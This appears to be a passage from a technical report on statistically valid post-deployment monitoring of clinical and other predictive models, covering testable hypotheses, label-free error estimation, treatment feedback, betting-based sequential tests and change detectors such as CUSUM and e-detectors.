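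Much of the disagreement depends on whether the recipient can check the explanation against something they know. The loan applicant knows her income, so the right in Article 86 is valuable to her even if the explanation is crude. A clinician facing an unfamiliar combination of risk factors has no similar knowledge to check against, and neither of them can tell from one explained decision that the system's error rate has risen. The duties on consistent performance and post-market monitoring must protect against that kind of failure, and they depend on what the operator chooses to measure.

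## Choosing what to watch

Article 15 of the AI Act requires a high-risk system to perform consistently. To test this statistically, providers and deployers first have to restate the requirement as a claim that data could contradict.

### From a duty to a testable statement

A testable claim includes a quantity, a tolerated level, a population and a time scale. The hospital might claim that the average error rate for adult inpatients since installation is at most 15%. Statisticians call such a claim the null hypothesis. The monitor raises an alarm when the data would be very unlikely if the claim were true. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) recommends framing all monitoring of medical AI this way, with separate hypotheses about whether the patients have changed and whether performance has fallen.

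The choice of quantity matters because a model's error rate can stay normal even when the model fails completely. Suppose 10% of the hospital's patients deteriorate and the model's usual error rate is also 10%. If a software fault stopped the model from issuing any warnings, it would be wrong only about the patients who deteriorate, so its error rate would still be 10%. To detect the fault, the hospital would need a second quantity, such as the share of deteriorating patients whom the model flagged.

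The tolerated level can be a fixed number or a margin above earlier performance. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* uses a margin, and states the null hypothesis as

R̄ₜ ≤ R₀ + ε, at every step t

Here R₀ is the expected loss before release, R̄ₜ is the expected loss averaged over all steps so far, and ε is the margin. With R₀ at 10% and ε at five percentage points, the limit is the hospital's 15%. But R₀ can only be estimated. If the hospital measured 10% on 1,000 test cases, the true rate could be as high as 13.9% (by Hoeffding's inequality, at 95% confidence), so a careful monitor would need evidence that the live rate had passed 18.9%. Setting the limit directly at 15% avoids this loss of sensitivity.

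An average over all patients can hide serious harm to a small group. If the error rate rises from 10% to 50% for one patient in ten and stays at 10% for everyone else, the overall rate rises only to 14%, which is within the hospital's limit. A separate limit for the group would reveal the problem, but slowly, because the group accounts for only five predictions a day.

The time scale can matter even more. Suppose the model's error rate is 10% for 100 days and then jumps to 25%. The average since installation takes another 50 days to pass 15%, even if the hospital knows every error rate exactly. If the jump came after a year at 10%, it would take six months. A claim about the average since installation suits an operator who cares about total harm over the model's life. An operator who needs to react within days should make the claim about a recent window instead, or use a test designed to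 detect a change.

### What each signal can miss

An operator can watch several signals, and only two of those in the table require outcomes.

| Signal | Needs outcomes | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed errors | Yes | More wrong predictions in the chosen population | Recent failures whose outcomes are still pending |
| Calibration | Yes | Risk estimates that are too high or too low | A model that gives everyone the average risk |
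| Input distribution | No | A new mix of patients, or a broken data feed | Relationship shifts |
| Output distribution | No | Changes that raise or lower the scores | Relationship shifts, and input changes whose effects on the scores cancel out |
| Consistency between similar inputs | No | Unstable or arbitrary outputs | Errors that the model makes consistently |

A predictor is calibrated if events to which it gives a probability of 10% happen 10% of the time. Calibration can fail while the error rate stays the same. For example, a model might start giving a risk of 40% instead of 10% to a group of patients of whom 10% deteriorate. If it issues a warning only above 50%, none of its yes-or-no predictions change, but a doctor who reads the score sees four times the true risk.

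The Brier score reflects both kinds of failure. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is coded as 1 or 0. In this example it doubles, from 0.09 to 0.18. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) applies its monitor to both the Brier score and the error rate.

A change in the inputs may be harmless or even beneficial. If the hospital opens a ward for routine surgery and the share of complex patients falls from 20% to 10%, the model's error rate falls from 10% to 7.5%. A monitor of inputs would raise an alarm even though the model's performance had improved.

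A relationship shift, by contrast, can raise the error rate while leaving every input unchanged. In the blood-pressure guidelines example, patients may arrive with the same medication histories as before. A fixed model then gives them the same scores, so the distribution of outputs also stays the same. No test that uses only inputs and outputs can detect such a shift, however much data is available.

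Monitoring the inputs is still worthwhile because it takes little effort and works immediately. Most of the performance loss that Ötles found in a live infection model came from changes in data handling, which an input check has a good chance of detecting. However, stable inputs are not evidence that the predictions are still accurate.

### Estimating errors without outcomes

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, replace the missing outcomes with a second model. It estimates, from the inputs alone, how large an error the main model is likely to make on each case. This can be easier than the original task, because the second model only has to recognize the kinds of patient on whom the main model does poorly. The method has four steps:

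1. Train the second model on past cases with known outcomes, so that it learns to estimate the main model's error.
2. On other past cases, choose a threshold, and flag every case whose estimated error exceeds it. Amoukou and colleagues accept only thresholds at which at most 20% of flags are false. Among those, they choose the one that catches the largest share of real errors.
3. In live use, compute the share of cases flagged, and subtract the share of all cases that were false flags in the past data. The result is a conservative estimate of the live error rate.
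4. Raise an alarm when this estimate, with an allowance for chance, exceeds the tolerated level.

Suppose the hospital has 1,000 past cases, including 100 errors. The second model flags 80 cases, 64 correctly and 16 falsely, so false flags make up 1.6% of all cases. If it later flags 20% of live cases, the estimated error rate is at least 20% − 1.6% = 18.4%, above the tolerated 15%.

The subtraction is valid only if false flags are, on average, no more common in live use than in the past data. This assumption fails if the hospital starts admitting patients who resemble the difficult ones but whom the main model handles well. If false flags rose to 12% of all cases, real errors would account for only 8 of the 20 percentage points flagged, and the alarm could be false.

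The method misses a relationship shift even when its assumption holds. If new guidelines raise the error rate to 25% while the inputs stay the same, the second model still flags 8% of cases, and the estimate stays at 6.4%. The mathematical guarantee covers only false alarms, not missed harmful changes. Amoukou and colleagues also offer a more sensitive version, which compares the live estimate with the 6.4% of past cases that were correctly flagged errors instead of the full 10% that were errors. This version would detect smaller rises, but it would also miss this shift.

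Amoukou and colleagues tested that version on thousands of artificial shifts in four data sets. The second models were poor, explaining only 10% to 26% of the variation in error, yet the monitor caught 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Averaging the second models' estimates instead caught 67%, with 41% of alarms false. However, the design favored the method because it made the main model's weakness easy to recognize from the inputs. The researchers had removed many cases of one kind from the training data, such as those with high values of one feature, and then fed such cases back in.

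A harder test used US census data. Models trained to predict whether people in one state earned more than $50,000 in 2014 were then applied to the other states and to later years. The monitor caught only 48% of harmful shifts, although just 2% of its alarms were false. One likely reason is that the same job and education can bring different incomes in different states, which is a relationship shift.

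A predictor that reports probabilities can also estimate its own chance of error. If its most likely answer has a probability of 70%, the implied chance of error is 30%. Schirmer and colleagues use this figure in place of a second model. They don't require the probabilities to be accurate, only that wrong answers tend to have lower confidence than right ones. Their assumption is also looser, since it allows false flags to become more common as long as the errors the monitor misses offset them. The approach fails when a model becomes confidently wrong. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* reports an experiment with increasingly noisy images in which this monitor never raised an alarm, although the true error rate had passed the limit.

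Some predictors keep updating while in use, which affects the choice of signal. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, found that a forecaster's updates can hide a lasting change from a monitor that watches the updated forecasts, while the errors of a frozen copy still reveal it. An operator can watch the frozen copy's errors to detect changes in the world and the live version's errors to see whether users are receiving worse predictions.

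Disagreement between models is another signal that can be monitored without knowing outcomes. A policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI) describes a monitor that compares a radiology model for detecting brain bleeds with five independent models. When the models disagree, the radiologist knows to look more carefully. The monitor does not require access to the main model's internal workings, but it will miss any error that all six models share, such as one caused by a scanner setting absent from their training data.

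### Combining a few outcomes with many guesses

Hospitals can often check some outcomes, even if checking them all would cost too much. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* combines these checked cases with guesses about the rest. A second model guesses the outcome of every case, and the checked cases show how far its guesses distort the error rate. In its simplest form, the estimate is:

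estimated error rate = (guessed error rate on unchecked cases) + (true error rate − guessed error rate, both on checked cases)

Suppose that over ten days staff review 100 randomly chosen charts and leave 400 unreviewed. Going by the guessed outcomes, the main model erred on 18% of the unreviewed charts. On the reviewed charts, the guesses implied 17 errors, but the model made 24. Adding this difference of seven percentage points to 18% gives an estimated error rate of 25%.

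The estimate is right on average however bad the guesses are, because the correction removes their bias, and better guesses make it more precise. Chance would typically move an estimate based on the 100 reviewed charts alone by about 4.3 points, compared with about 3.5 points for the combined estimate if the guesses misjudged only nine of those charts. The full method also weights the guesses by how well they have matched true errors so far, so it relies almost entirely on the checked cases if the guesses prove worthless.

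In the experiment with noisy images, each step supplied one checked case and 15 unchecked ones. The true error rate passed the limit at step 600. The combined method raised its alarm at about step 760, compared with step 800 for a monitor that used only the checked cases. In a second experiment, on a language model answering questions, the error rate passed the limit at step 280. The combined method raised its alarm at about step 500, and the other monitor at about step 530. The gain was modest. The default settings allowed a false-alarm probability of up to 25% over the whole run.

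The method needs new checked cases at every step, and they must be a fair sample of all current cases. Hospitals could easily break this condition. If staff review a chart only after a complaint, the checked cases will contain too many errors and the estimate will overstate how common errors are. If outcomes take 30 days to arrive, the correction will describe last month's patients. With that delay, a relationship shift would leave both the guesses and the correction out of date, and the estimate could look reassuring for weeks.

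*Extending Prediction-Powered Inference Through Conformal Prediction* (Csillag, Struchiner and colleagues, 2025) replaces each guess with a set of plausible outcomes. Conformal prediction builds these sets to miss the true outcome at a chosen rate, such as 5%. For a hospital patient, the set may contain "deteriorates", "does not deteriorate" or both. The monitor counts an error only when the main model's prediction matches no outcome in the set, then subtracts the miss rate from the share of cases counted as errors. If it counts errors in 28% of cases and the sets miss 5% of outcomes, the model's error rate must be at least 23%.

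This version can use whatever outcomes arrive, so nobody has to select cases for review. Csillag and colleagues tested it on a model that predicts forest cover type, feeding the model more and more difficult cases. The method detected the model's decline much sooner than a monitor that used only the occasional true outcomes. However, it depends on the miss rate staying close to 5%, and a sudden change between the arrival of two outcomes could push the rate well above that before the sets adjust. The method also loses power when the model is unsure, because a set that contains both outcomes can never count as an error.

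### When a correct warning prevents the event

All of these methods assume that the recorded outcome is a fair test of the prediction. Medical treatment breaks that assumption because a correct warning can lead staff to prevent the event, as in the blood-pressure example. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes such a model as a victim of its own success.

When the patients a model flags are treated, more effective treatment makes the model look less accurate. Suppose the model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without treatment. If treatment prevents this in half of them, 20 deteriorate, and only 20% of the warnings look correct. If it prevents this in nine out of ten, only 4% of the warnings look correct. Ansari and colleagues point out that a monitor that ignores this effect is most misleading when the model is doing the most good.

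The opposite error, trusting a harmful model because its predictions prove accurate, is more dangerous. Suppose a model predicts that certain patients will not survive a demanding treatment, so doctors withhold it and the patients die. Every prediction appears correct, although some of the patients might have lived if treated. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* describes when a model can cause this kind of harm while its measured performance remains good. It also finds that a drop in discrimination, meaning how well the scores separate patients who have the event from those who don't, may be a sign that the model is helping. Stable or falling performance therefore can't be interpreted without considering how clinicians act on the predictions.

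One remedy is to withhold the model's output for a random sample of patients and measure accuracy only on those patients. Ansari and colleagues object that once clinicians rely on a model, patients without its output may receive worse care. This approach also collects data slowly. If the hospital withheld five of its 50 predictions a day, it would have 35 usable outcomes a week instead of 350.

An operator may first want to know whether predictions influence outcomes at all. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes an intervention test that gives a yes-or-no answer, and suggests repeating it because the influence may change over time. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of the subject, describes CheckerBoard, a method meant to distinguish drift caused by the model from drift with outside causes.

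### Six ways to monitor a readmission model

*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024), written by a team that included FDA staff, compares several ways of handling treatment feedback. Its example is a hypothetical model that predicts whether a patient will have an unplanned return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. The clinician sees the prediction and either books a follow-up appointment for five days later, which may prevent the return, or discharges the patient without one.

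They considered three claims that a monitor could test. The most familiar is about the model's average predictive values, which measure how often patients flagged as high-risk return and how often the others do not. A stricter claim sets a limit on these values in each subgroup. The strictest is that the model is not overconfident about any kind of patient. If a model predicts an 80% risk for a group of patients and 60% of them return, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

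Each claim can be tested with data from ordinary care, where clinicians choose the treatment, or from patients whom the hospital assigns to a treatment at random. That makes six procedures, which rest on different assumptions:

| Claim to test | Random assignment | Clinicians choose |
|---|---|---|
| Average predictive values stay above a limit | Every patient has some chance of either treatment | The same, and the records contain everything that influences both treatment and outcome |
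| Predictive values stay above a limit in each subgroup | As above | As above |
| The model is not overconfident about any kind of patient | No further assumption | The records contain everything that influences both treatment and outcome |

The procedures need "some chance of either treatment" because of how they correct for feedback. They estimate how flagged patients would fare without a follow-up by giving more weight to the few who didn't get one. If 80% of flagged patients get a follow-up, each of the others counts five times. If clinicians come to trust the model so much that 98% get one, each of the others counts 50 times, and the model's predictive values become harder to monitor because the result depends on a handful of patients.

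If the data come from ordinary care, the hospital must also run the model for a while before monitoring, to learn how clinicians assign follow-ups. The test for overconfidence avoids both difficulties. It compares each patient's outcome with the risk the model predicted for the treatment the patient received, so it needs no weights.

Feng and colleagues ran all six procedures, and a naive one that ignored feedback, in simulations where true risk suddenly rose after the first 500 patients. They varied the size of the rise (10% or 20%), the treatment it affected, and whether the rise affected everyone, a subgroup that the monitor tracked, or one that was defined wrongly in the monitor. Each of the six had a false-alarm probability of 10% over 4,000 patients.

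The naive procedure was the fastest to detect a change that affected everyone, but partly because follow-ups had already made the model's warnings look wrong before anything changed. In other settings it was among the slowest. Among the procedures that corrected for feedback, the test for overconfidence was consistently the most likely to detect the change, and its advantage tended to be larger when the change was small or confined to a subgroup. Neither of the tests based on predictive values was always better than the other.

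Random assignment sped up detection when the change affected patients who got a follow-up, because more of them entered the data, but slowed it when the change affected patients without one, who were already common in ordinary care. The source of the data made little difference to the overconfidence test, so Feng and colleagues consider running that test on ordinary data a reasonable choice for this model.

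A drawback of the recommendation is that an alarm for overconfidence is harder to interpret than a fall in predictive value, which regulators and clinicians already understand. The alarm may come from one small group, or from a flaw the model had when it was first deployed. To avoid alarms from such a flaw, the provider may have to recalibrate the model before monitoring starts. The simulations also didn't test what happens when clinicians act on information missing from the records, such as how frail a patient looks. This is likely to happen often in a real hospital, and it would bias every procedure in the right-hand column.

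### Consistency between similar inputs

A bank's model might approve one loan applicant and reject another whose income is €100 higher and who is otherwise identical. Nobody needs to wait for either loan to default to see that something is wrong. Clemont, a tool by Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*, looks for such pairs while a model runs. It stores every past input and output. When a new case x arrives with output z, it raises an alarm if some past case x′ with output z′ satisfies

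distance(x, x′) ≤ ε and distance(z, z′) > δ

where the operator chooses ε and δ. The alarm comes with a list of all the conflicting past cases, which a loan officer can then compare with the new one.

The same rule covers several properties, depending on how the operator measures distance. Measuring distance between pixels tests whether tiny alterations to an image change the model's answer, while measuring it between people's relevant characteristics tests individual fairness, the principle that similar people should be treated similarly. It is usually infeasible to prove before release that a large network satisfies such a property for every possible input. Clemont checks only the inputs the model actually receives and treats the model as a black box, so the model's size doesn't matter.

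The main difficulty is speed, because the tool has to search a growing history before the next case arrives. Gupta and colleagues compared a plain search through all past cases with several kinds of index. On three standard fairness data sets, with 1,000 to 48,800 records, each check took at most about five milliseconds on a laptop. But for large images, with about 150,000 values each, a check needed 0.62 seconds on 16 parallel threads and about 65 gigabytes of memory. A hospital that makes 50 predictions a day, or about 18,000 a year, would have no trouble with speed.

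The tool found violations in almost every model tested. For ordinary models on the fairness data sets, between 0% and 55% of cases conflicted with an earlier one. Image models trained to resist small alterations had about 79% fewer violations than a standard model on one set of images, 76% fewer on another, and only 8% fewer on a third.

Clemont reports every pair that meets its definition and no others, but a pair can meet the definition without indicating a fault. If the hospital's model issues warnings above a risk of 50%, two nearly identical patients with risks of 49% and 51% will get different outputs. Comparing the risk scores instead of the yes-or-no warnings avoids most of these alarms. The share of conflicting cases will also tend to rise as the history grows, because each new patient is compared with more past patients. To track that share over time, an operator should compare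 new cases with a fixed reference set or a recent window of constant size.

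## Testing for a rise in the error rate

To test the claim that the error rate is at most 15%, a monitor needs a rule for when the evidence against the claim justifies an alarm. In the simplest case, the hospital learns every outcome soon after the prediction and scores each prediction as right or wrong. Even then, ordinary significance tests give too many false alarms, because a monitor checks its data repeatedly.

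### Why repeated looking causes false alarms

A significance test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if someone runs it once, on a sample whose size they fixed in advance. Suppose the hospital runs such a test on each day's predictions for 30 days while the true error rate stays at exactly 15%. If the days are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95³⁰ = 78.5%

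The hospital could instead run the test every day on all the data collected so far. False alarms would then build up more slowly, because successive tests share most of their data. But if the error rate is exactly 15%, repeating the test indefinitely is still certain to produce a false alarm.

Podkopaev and Ramdas showed the effect with simulated yes-or-no data. They computed a standard lower confidence bound on the average, designed to be wrong 10% of the time. It met that target when they checked it once per data set. When they recomputed it as each data set grew to 1,000 observations, the share of data sets in which it had been wrong at least once quickly passed 10%.

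The traditional remedy is to divide the permitted false-alarm probability among the tests. If the hospital allows 5% over 30 days, each daily test gets 0.17%, and an alarm requires at least 17 errors among the day's 50 predictions. If the error rate rose to 25%, the alarm would take about ten days on average. Testing also could not continue past day 30 without exceeding the permitted 5%. Podkopaev and Ramdas tried dividing the probability among an endless series of tests, with later tests getting smaller shares. The resulting bounds were valid but looser than those from a method based on betting.

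### Betting against the tolerated rate

Imagine a bettor who starts with one unit of money and bets, before each outcome is known, that the model's prediction will prove wrong. The odds are fair if the model errs exactly 15% of the time. The bettor's wealth W after prediction t is

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ × (1 + λ(eₜ − 0.15))

where eₜ is 1 if the prediction was wrong and 0 if it was right, and λ is the size of the bet. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, use this formula to monitor deployed models. The bettor may change λ at every step, but only on the basis of past outcomes. Keeping it between 0 and 1/0.15, or about 6.67, ensures that wealth never becomes negative.

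With λ = 0.784, each error multiplies wealth by 1.667 and each correct prediction multiplies it by 0.882. Three errors in ten predictions nearly double the bettor's wealth, while one error in ten cuts it almost in half. If the true error rate is 15%, the average multiplier is 0.15 × 1.667 + 0.85 × 0.882 = 1, so the bettor can't expect to gain. If the rate is lower, the bettor should expect to lose. High wealth is therefore evidence that the error rate is above 15%.

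A bet of 0.784, which equals (0.25 − 0.15) / (0.15 × 0.85), makes wealth grow fastest when the true error rate is 25%. With this bet, the two multipliers are 0.25/0.15 and 0.75/0.85. Each is the probability of an outcome at an error rate of 25% divided by its probability at 15%. Statisticians call the product of such ratios a likelihood ratio.

Because wealth grows by multiplication, its speed is easiest to measure in logarithms. At an error rate of 25%, the average growth in log-wealth is

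0.25 × ln 1.667 + 0.75 × ln 0.882 ≈ 0.034 per prediction

On average, reaching a wealth of 100 takes about ln 100 / 0.034 ≈ 136 predictions, or 2.7 days. Individual runs would typically differ from this by about two days.

### Ville's inequality

A hospital that raises an alarm at a wealth of 100 has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false one. This follows from a result that the French mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939. If wealth starts at 1, never becomes negative and can't be expected to grow, then

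P(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

This is because no plan for when to stop can make a fair game profitable on average. Suppose the bettor starts with one unit and plans to stop on reaching 100. If the chance of getting there were 2%, those runs alone would bring the average final wealth to at least 0.02 × 100 = 2. But the average can't exceed the starting unit, so the chance is at most 1%.

Statisticians call such a test anytime-valid because its false-alarm guarantee holds however often staff check the results and whenever they stop. They could check the wealth after every prediction, skip a weekend, or keep collecting data because the result looked borderline. A hospital that accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm could use a threshold of 20. If the model's error rate were 25%, the wealth would reach that threshold after about 89 predictions.

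The guarantee requires that each prediction's chance of being wrong, given everything seen so far, is at most 15%, though this chance may vary from one prediction to the next. Errors that come in clusters can break this condition even when the long-run error rate is only 10%, because one error can raise the chance of another above 15%. Ville's inequality limits only the chance of a false alarm, so low wealth does not prove that the model is working well.

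### Choosing the size of the bet

A bet tuned to a large rise can miss a small one. With λ = 0.784, log-wealth tends to fall unless the error rate exceeds 19.7%. A model with an 18% error rate would be worse than the hospital tolerates but would have only about a one-in-five chance of ever setting off the alarm.

A smaller bet detects small rises sooner. With λ = 0.392, the best choice for an error rate of 20%, the bettor needs about 510 predictions, or ten days, to reach 100 at that error rate. The larger bet would need about 2,260, or 45 days. At an error rate of 25%, the smaller bet is slightly slower, needing 174 predictions instead of 136.

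The hospital can also put half of the starting unit on each bet and add up the proceeds. The total reaches 100 once either half has grown to about 200 times its starting value. This takes about 590 predictions at an error rate of 20% and about 160 at 25%, so not knowing the size of the rise in advance delays detection only a little.

Timans and colleagues adjust the bet as outcomes arrive. For the hospital, their rule would be

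λ = (m − 0.15) / (v + (m − 0.15)²)

where m and v are the mean and variance of the errors observed so far. If m is below 0.15 the bettor stakes nothing, and the rule caps λ at 3.33, half the largest permitted value. The bet grows when the observed error rate is far above the limit.

### The late-change problem

A long good record makes the basic test very slow. At the normal error rate of 10%, a bettor who keeps λ at 0.784 loses about 0.062 in log-wealth with every prediction. After 1,000 good predictions, or 20 days, the original unit has shrunk to about 2 × 10⁻²⁷. If the error rate then rises to 25%, the bettor must first win all of this back. Reaching 100 takes about

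(61.6 + 4.6) / 0.034 ≈ 1,960 predictions

or 39 days, compared with 2.7 days if the rate had been 25% from the start. Each good day adds nearly two days to the delay, so after a good year the test would take almost two more years to detect the change. Timans and colleagues also find that, in the worst case, the delay grows in proportion to the time before the change.

The basic test is therefore suited to checking whether a newly installed model is bad from the start. A hospital could reasonably have used it in the first weeks with the Epic sepsis model, whose problem existed from the first day.

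A bettor who stakes nothing while the observed error rate is below 15% avoids most of the loss. But if that rate is an average over the whole record, then after 1,000 good predictions it takes another 500 to reach 15%, and the bettor stakes nothing for those ten days. Using only the last 350 predictions, or one week, shortens the wait to about 117 predictions. The false-alarm guarantee still holds, because each bet depends only on past outcomes. With a very short window, however, the bettor will often bet on chance fluctuations and lose.

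### Restarting the test with CUSUM and e-detectors

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a method from the 1950s that forgets good performance. Whenever wealth drops below 1, the monitor tops it up to 1 before the next bet:

Cₜ = max(Cₜ₋₁, 1) × (1 + λ(eₜ − 0.15))

A related method, Shiryaev–Roberts, lets a new bettor with one unit join before every prediction and tracks the total wealth of all the bettors:

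Sₜ = (Sₜ₋₁ + 1) × (1 + λ(eₜ − 0.15))

With either method, the losses from a good year no longer delay detection of a new failure. However, Ville's inequality doesn't apply to either method, because each addition of fresh money creates another chance of a false alarm. If the error rate stays at 15% for long enough, a false alarm is certain. The natural guarantee for such a monitor is therefore a minimum average run length, which is the average time until a false alarm.

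Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, prove a lower bound on the average time to a false alarm for a broad class of monitors. The argument is easiest to follow for Shiryaev–Roberts, where a new bettor joins with one unit at each prediction. While the error rate has not risen, the bets are at best fair, so the bettors' expected total wealth after n predictions is at most n. If the monitor stops at a time that depends on the data, their expected wealth is at most the expected number of predictions made by then. A monitor that raises an alarm when the total reaches 18,250 therefore runs for at least 18,250 predictions on average before a false alarm, or one year at 50 predictions a day. An e-detector is any non-negative measure of evidence whose expected value when the monitor stops is at most the expected number of observations. CUSUM qualifies because it equals the wealth of the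 richest bettor, which can't exceed the total.

By an approximate calculation, a bettor who joins when the error rate rises to 25% needs about ln 18,250 / 0.034 ≈ 290 predictions, or 5.8 days, to reach the threshold alone. The delay would be about the same whether the predictor had performed well for a week or a year before the rise. Shin and colleagues' formula for the longest possible average delay gives about 357 predictions, or 7.1 days. Shiryaev–Roberts adds up the wealth of everyone who joined around the time of the rise, and a standard approximation for independent errors puts its average delay nearer 180 predictions, or under four days.

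For CUSUM, a threshold of 18,250 is much higher than necessary. At a constant error rate of 15%, the average run length would be roughly 40 years. Lowering the threshold to about 420 reduces the average run length to one year and the delay to about 160 predictions, or three days. The hospital can calculate this lower threshold because the worst case for yes-or-no errors is a constant rate of 15%. When the worst case is unknown, as it may be for other measures such as the Brier score, Shin and colleagues recommend Shiryaev–Roberts with the guaranteed threshold, because it never raises its alarm later than CUSUM with the same threshold.

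The main advantage of e-detectors is that they need no model of how the data vary. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), a survey of betting methods, describes them as the first procedures known to guarantee an average run length in many such problems. Shin and colleagues tested one on the winning and losing margins of the Cleveland Cavaliers, a US basketball team, from 2010 to 2018. They looked for an improvement in the average margin from −1 or worse to better than +1, and assumed only that no margin would exceed 80 points. With a guaranteed average run length of 1,000 games, the detector raised its alarm during the 2014–15 season, after the star player LeBron James had returned. A conventional method would have needed a trustworthy model of the scores to set its threshold. However, one well-known example is weak evidence about typical delays.

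### Limiting false alarms over the monitor's whole life

A detector with an average run length of one year can still raise a false alarm within the first year. According to Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, the chance of a false alarm within the first m predictions is at most m divided by the threshold. For the hospital, that is at most 8.2% (1,500 / 18,250) in the first 30 days, but the bound gives no useful limit for the first year. If false alarms occur at a steady average rate of one a year, the chance of at least one in any given year is about 63%.

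A hospital that wants to limit the chance of ever having a false alarm can give later bettors less money, so that the starting sums never total more than one unit. Saha and Ramdas propose giving the bettor who joins before prediction s a share proportional to 1 / (s(1 + ln s)²). After 1,000 predictions, a new bettor receives about 0.00001 units. At an error rate of 25%, that sum grows to 100 units in about 480 predictions, or just under ten days. If the change comes after a year, growth to 100 units takes about 580 predictions, or just under 12 days. The hospital would detect the change several days later than with a one-year average run length, but the chance of a false alarm over the monitor's whole life would be at most 1%.

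The better guarantee depends on what happens after an alarm. If an analyst only has to look at some charts, one false alarm a year is a small burden. If the hospital must suspend the model and return the ward to manual scoring, it may be worth waiting a few more days for much stronger evidence, if the deadline for preventing harm allows it.

Saha and Ramdas designed their own method for cases in which nobody has declared a tolerated error rate. It bets against every possible constant error rate and raises an alarm only when the evidence rules out all of them. It could therefore raise an alarm over a rise from 10% to 14%, which the hospital would accept, or over an improvement from 10% to 5%. Like a test of exchangeability, it would miss a model that has been consistently poor since installation.

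### Comparing live performance with earlier performance

If the limit is a margin above the model's earlier error rate, the monitor must allow for uncertainty about both the old rate and the new one. Podkopaev and Ramdas do this with two confidence bounds:

1. Before release, compute an upper bound U on the old error rate from a sample kept out of training. The bound may be too low with probability at most δ/2.
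2. In live use, keep updating a lower bound Lₜ on the average error rate since release. The probability that it is ever too high is also at most δ/2.
3. Raise an alarm when Lₜ exceeds U plus the margin.

A false alarm can occur only if at least one of the bounds is wrong, so the probability of a false alarm is at most δ. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* uses the same alarm rule but combines a few checked outcomes with many guessed ones.

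One way to compute the lower bound is to have a separate bettor bet against each possible error rate. The bound is the lowest rate whose bettor has not yet reached a wealth of 2/δ. The bound passes 15% when the bettor against 15% reaches that wealth, so the confidence bound and the wealth test are two forms of the same method.

Podkopaev and Ramdas compared several bounds in a simulation with a margin of five percentage points. They changed the mix of the two classes a model had to tell apart, fed it up to 2,000 cases in batches of 50, and repeated each setting 250 times. The betting bound performed best, and bounds that account for how much the errors vary detected more of the harmful shifts, and sooner, than a bound that ignores variation.

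However, the betting bound assumes that the live error rate stays constant. For a rate that drifts, Podkopaev and Ramdas instead bound its average over time. They tried this by raising the share of one class from 25% to 85%, in steps of ten percentage points every 200 cases. The test consistently detected the harmful rise in the average error rate.

Another experiment used an image classifier that gives a set of possible labels instead of just one. The sets were meant to omit the correct label at most 10% of the time, with a margin of five percentage points. Podkopaev and Ramdas added three levels of artificial fog to the images, and only the thickest consistently caused an alarm. A person would have noticed the fog at every level, but the milder levels did not reliably push the miss rate past the margin.

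These results show that the procedure can ignore harmless changes, but most of the experiments introduced the shift at the start of monitoring. In a hospital, a harmful change may follow months of good performance, and those months would keep the average error rate since release below the limit long after the change.

Podkopaev and Ramdas point out that one can detect later changes by starting a new test at every step and raising an alarm as soon as any test does. The guaranteed average run length is then 1/δ, which is only ten predictions at a typical δ of 10%. A hospital that wanted an average of a year, or 18,250 predictions, between false alarms would have to run each test at δ = 1/18,250.

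### Testing the current error rate

Timans and colleagues test the claim that a model's expected error stays within the limit at every step, given what has happened so far. If the expected error rises above the limit after a good year, the claim becomes false immediately, even if the model's average error since release is still within the limit.

They use the test to find which decision thresholds are still safe. The hospital's model might issue a warning at a risk of 30%, 40% or 50%. The method keeps a separate wealth for each threshold and rejects a threshold once its wealth reaches 1/δ. If it rejects them all, changing the threshold will not help and the model needs updating. The false-alarm guarantee applies to each threshold separately, so it does not cover an operator who keeps switching to whichever remaining threshold looks best.

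The experiments covered three tasks, with the error limit and the permitted false-alarm probability both set at 10%. In the first, a model had to recognize images unlike its training data, and such images became more common in steps. In the second, a model trained on satellite images from 2002 to 2012 classified land use in images from 2013 to 2017. The third used records of a ship's gas turbine as its compressor wore out. In the second and third tasks, the model gave a set or range of answers, and an error meant the true answer was not in it.

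The table gives each monitor's average delay, in observations, when it used a window of the last 50. The plain average raises an alarm as soon as the observed error rate passes 10%. The cautious version of the wealth test is similar to one of Podkopaev and Ramdas's bounds.

| Task | Plain average | Wealth test | Cautious wealth test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar images | 77 | 349 | 833 |
| Satellite images | 101 | 239 | 334 |
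| Gas turbine | 146 | 394 | 1,077 |

The plain average was the fastest, but its false-alarm rate exceeded 10% for 71% of the candidate thresholds in the first task, 6% in the second and 9% in the third. The two wealth tests raised no false alarms in 50 runs of each task. Since the guarantee would have allowed some, this suggests that the tests were more conservative than necessary and that some of the delay was avoidable.

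A long memory also slowed detection in the experiments. Without the window, the wealth test's average delay rose from 349 to 563 observations on the unfamiliar images and from 394 to 1,416 on the turbine. The test was slower with a window of ten observations than with a window of 50 on all three tasks. Observing ten cases at each step instead of one reduced the delay on the unfamiliar images from 349 steps to 176, but required about 1,760 observations.

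Podkopaev and Ramdas also monitor an average, but they raise an alarm only when a confidence bound passes the limit. This prevents most of these false alarms, so the comparison with the plain average should not count against them. Timans and colleagues did not include CUSUM or Shiryaev–Roberts in their experiments, so the results don't show whether their method detects a late change faster than a restarted test.

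### When a Shewhart chart is enough

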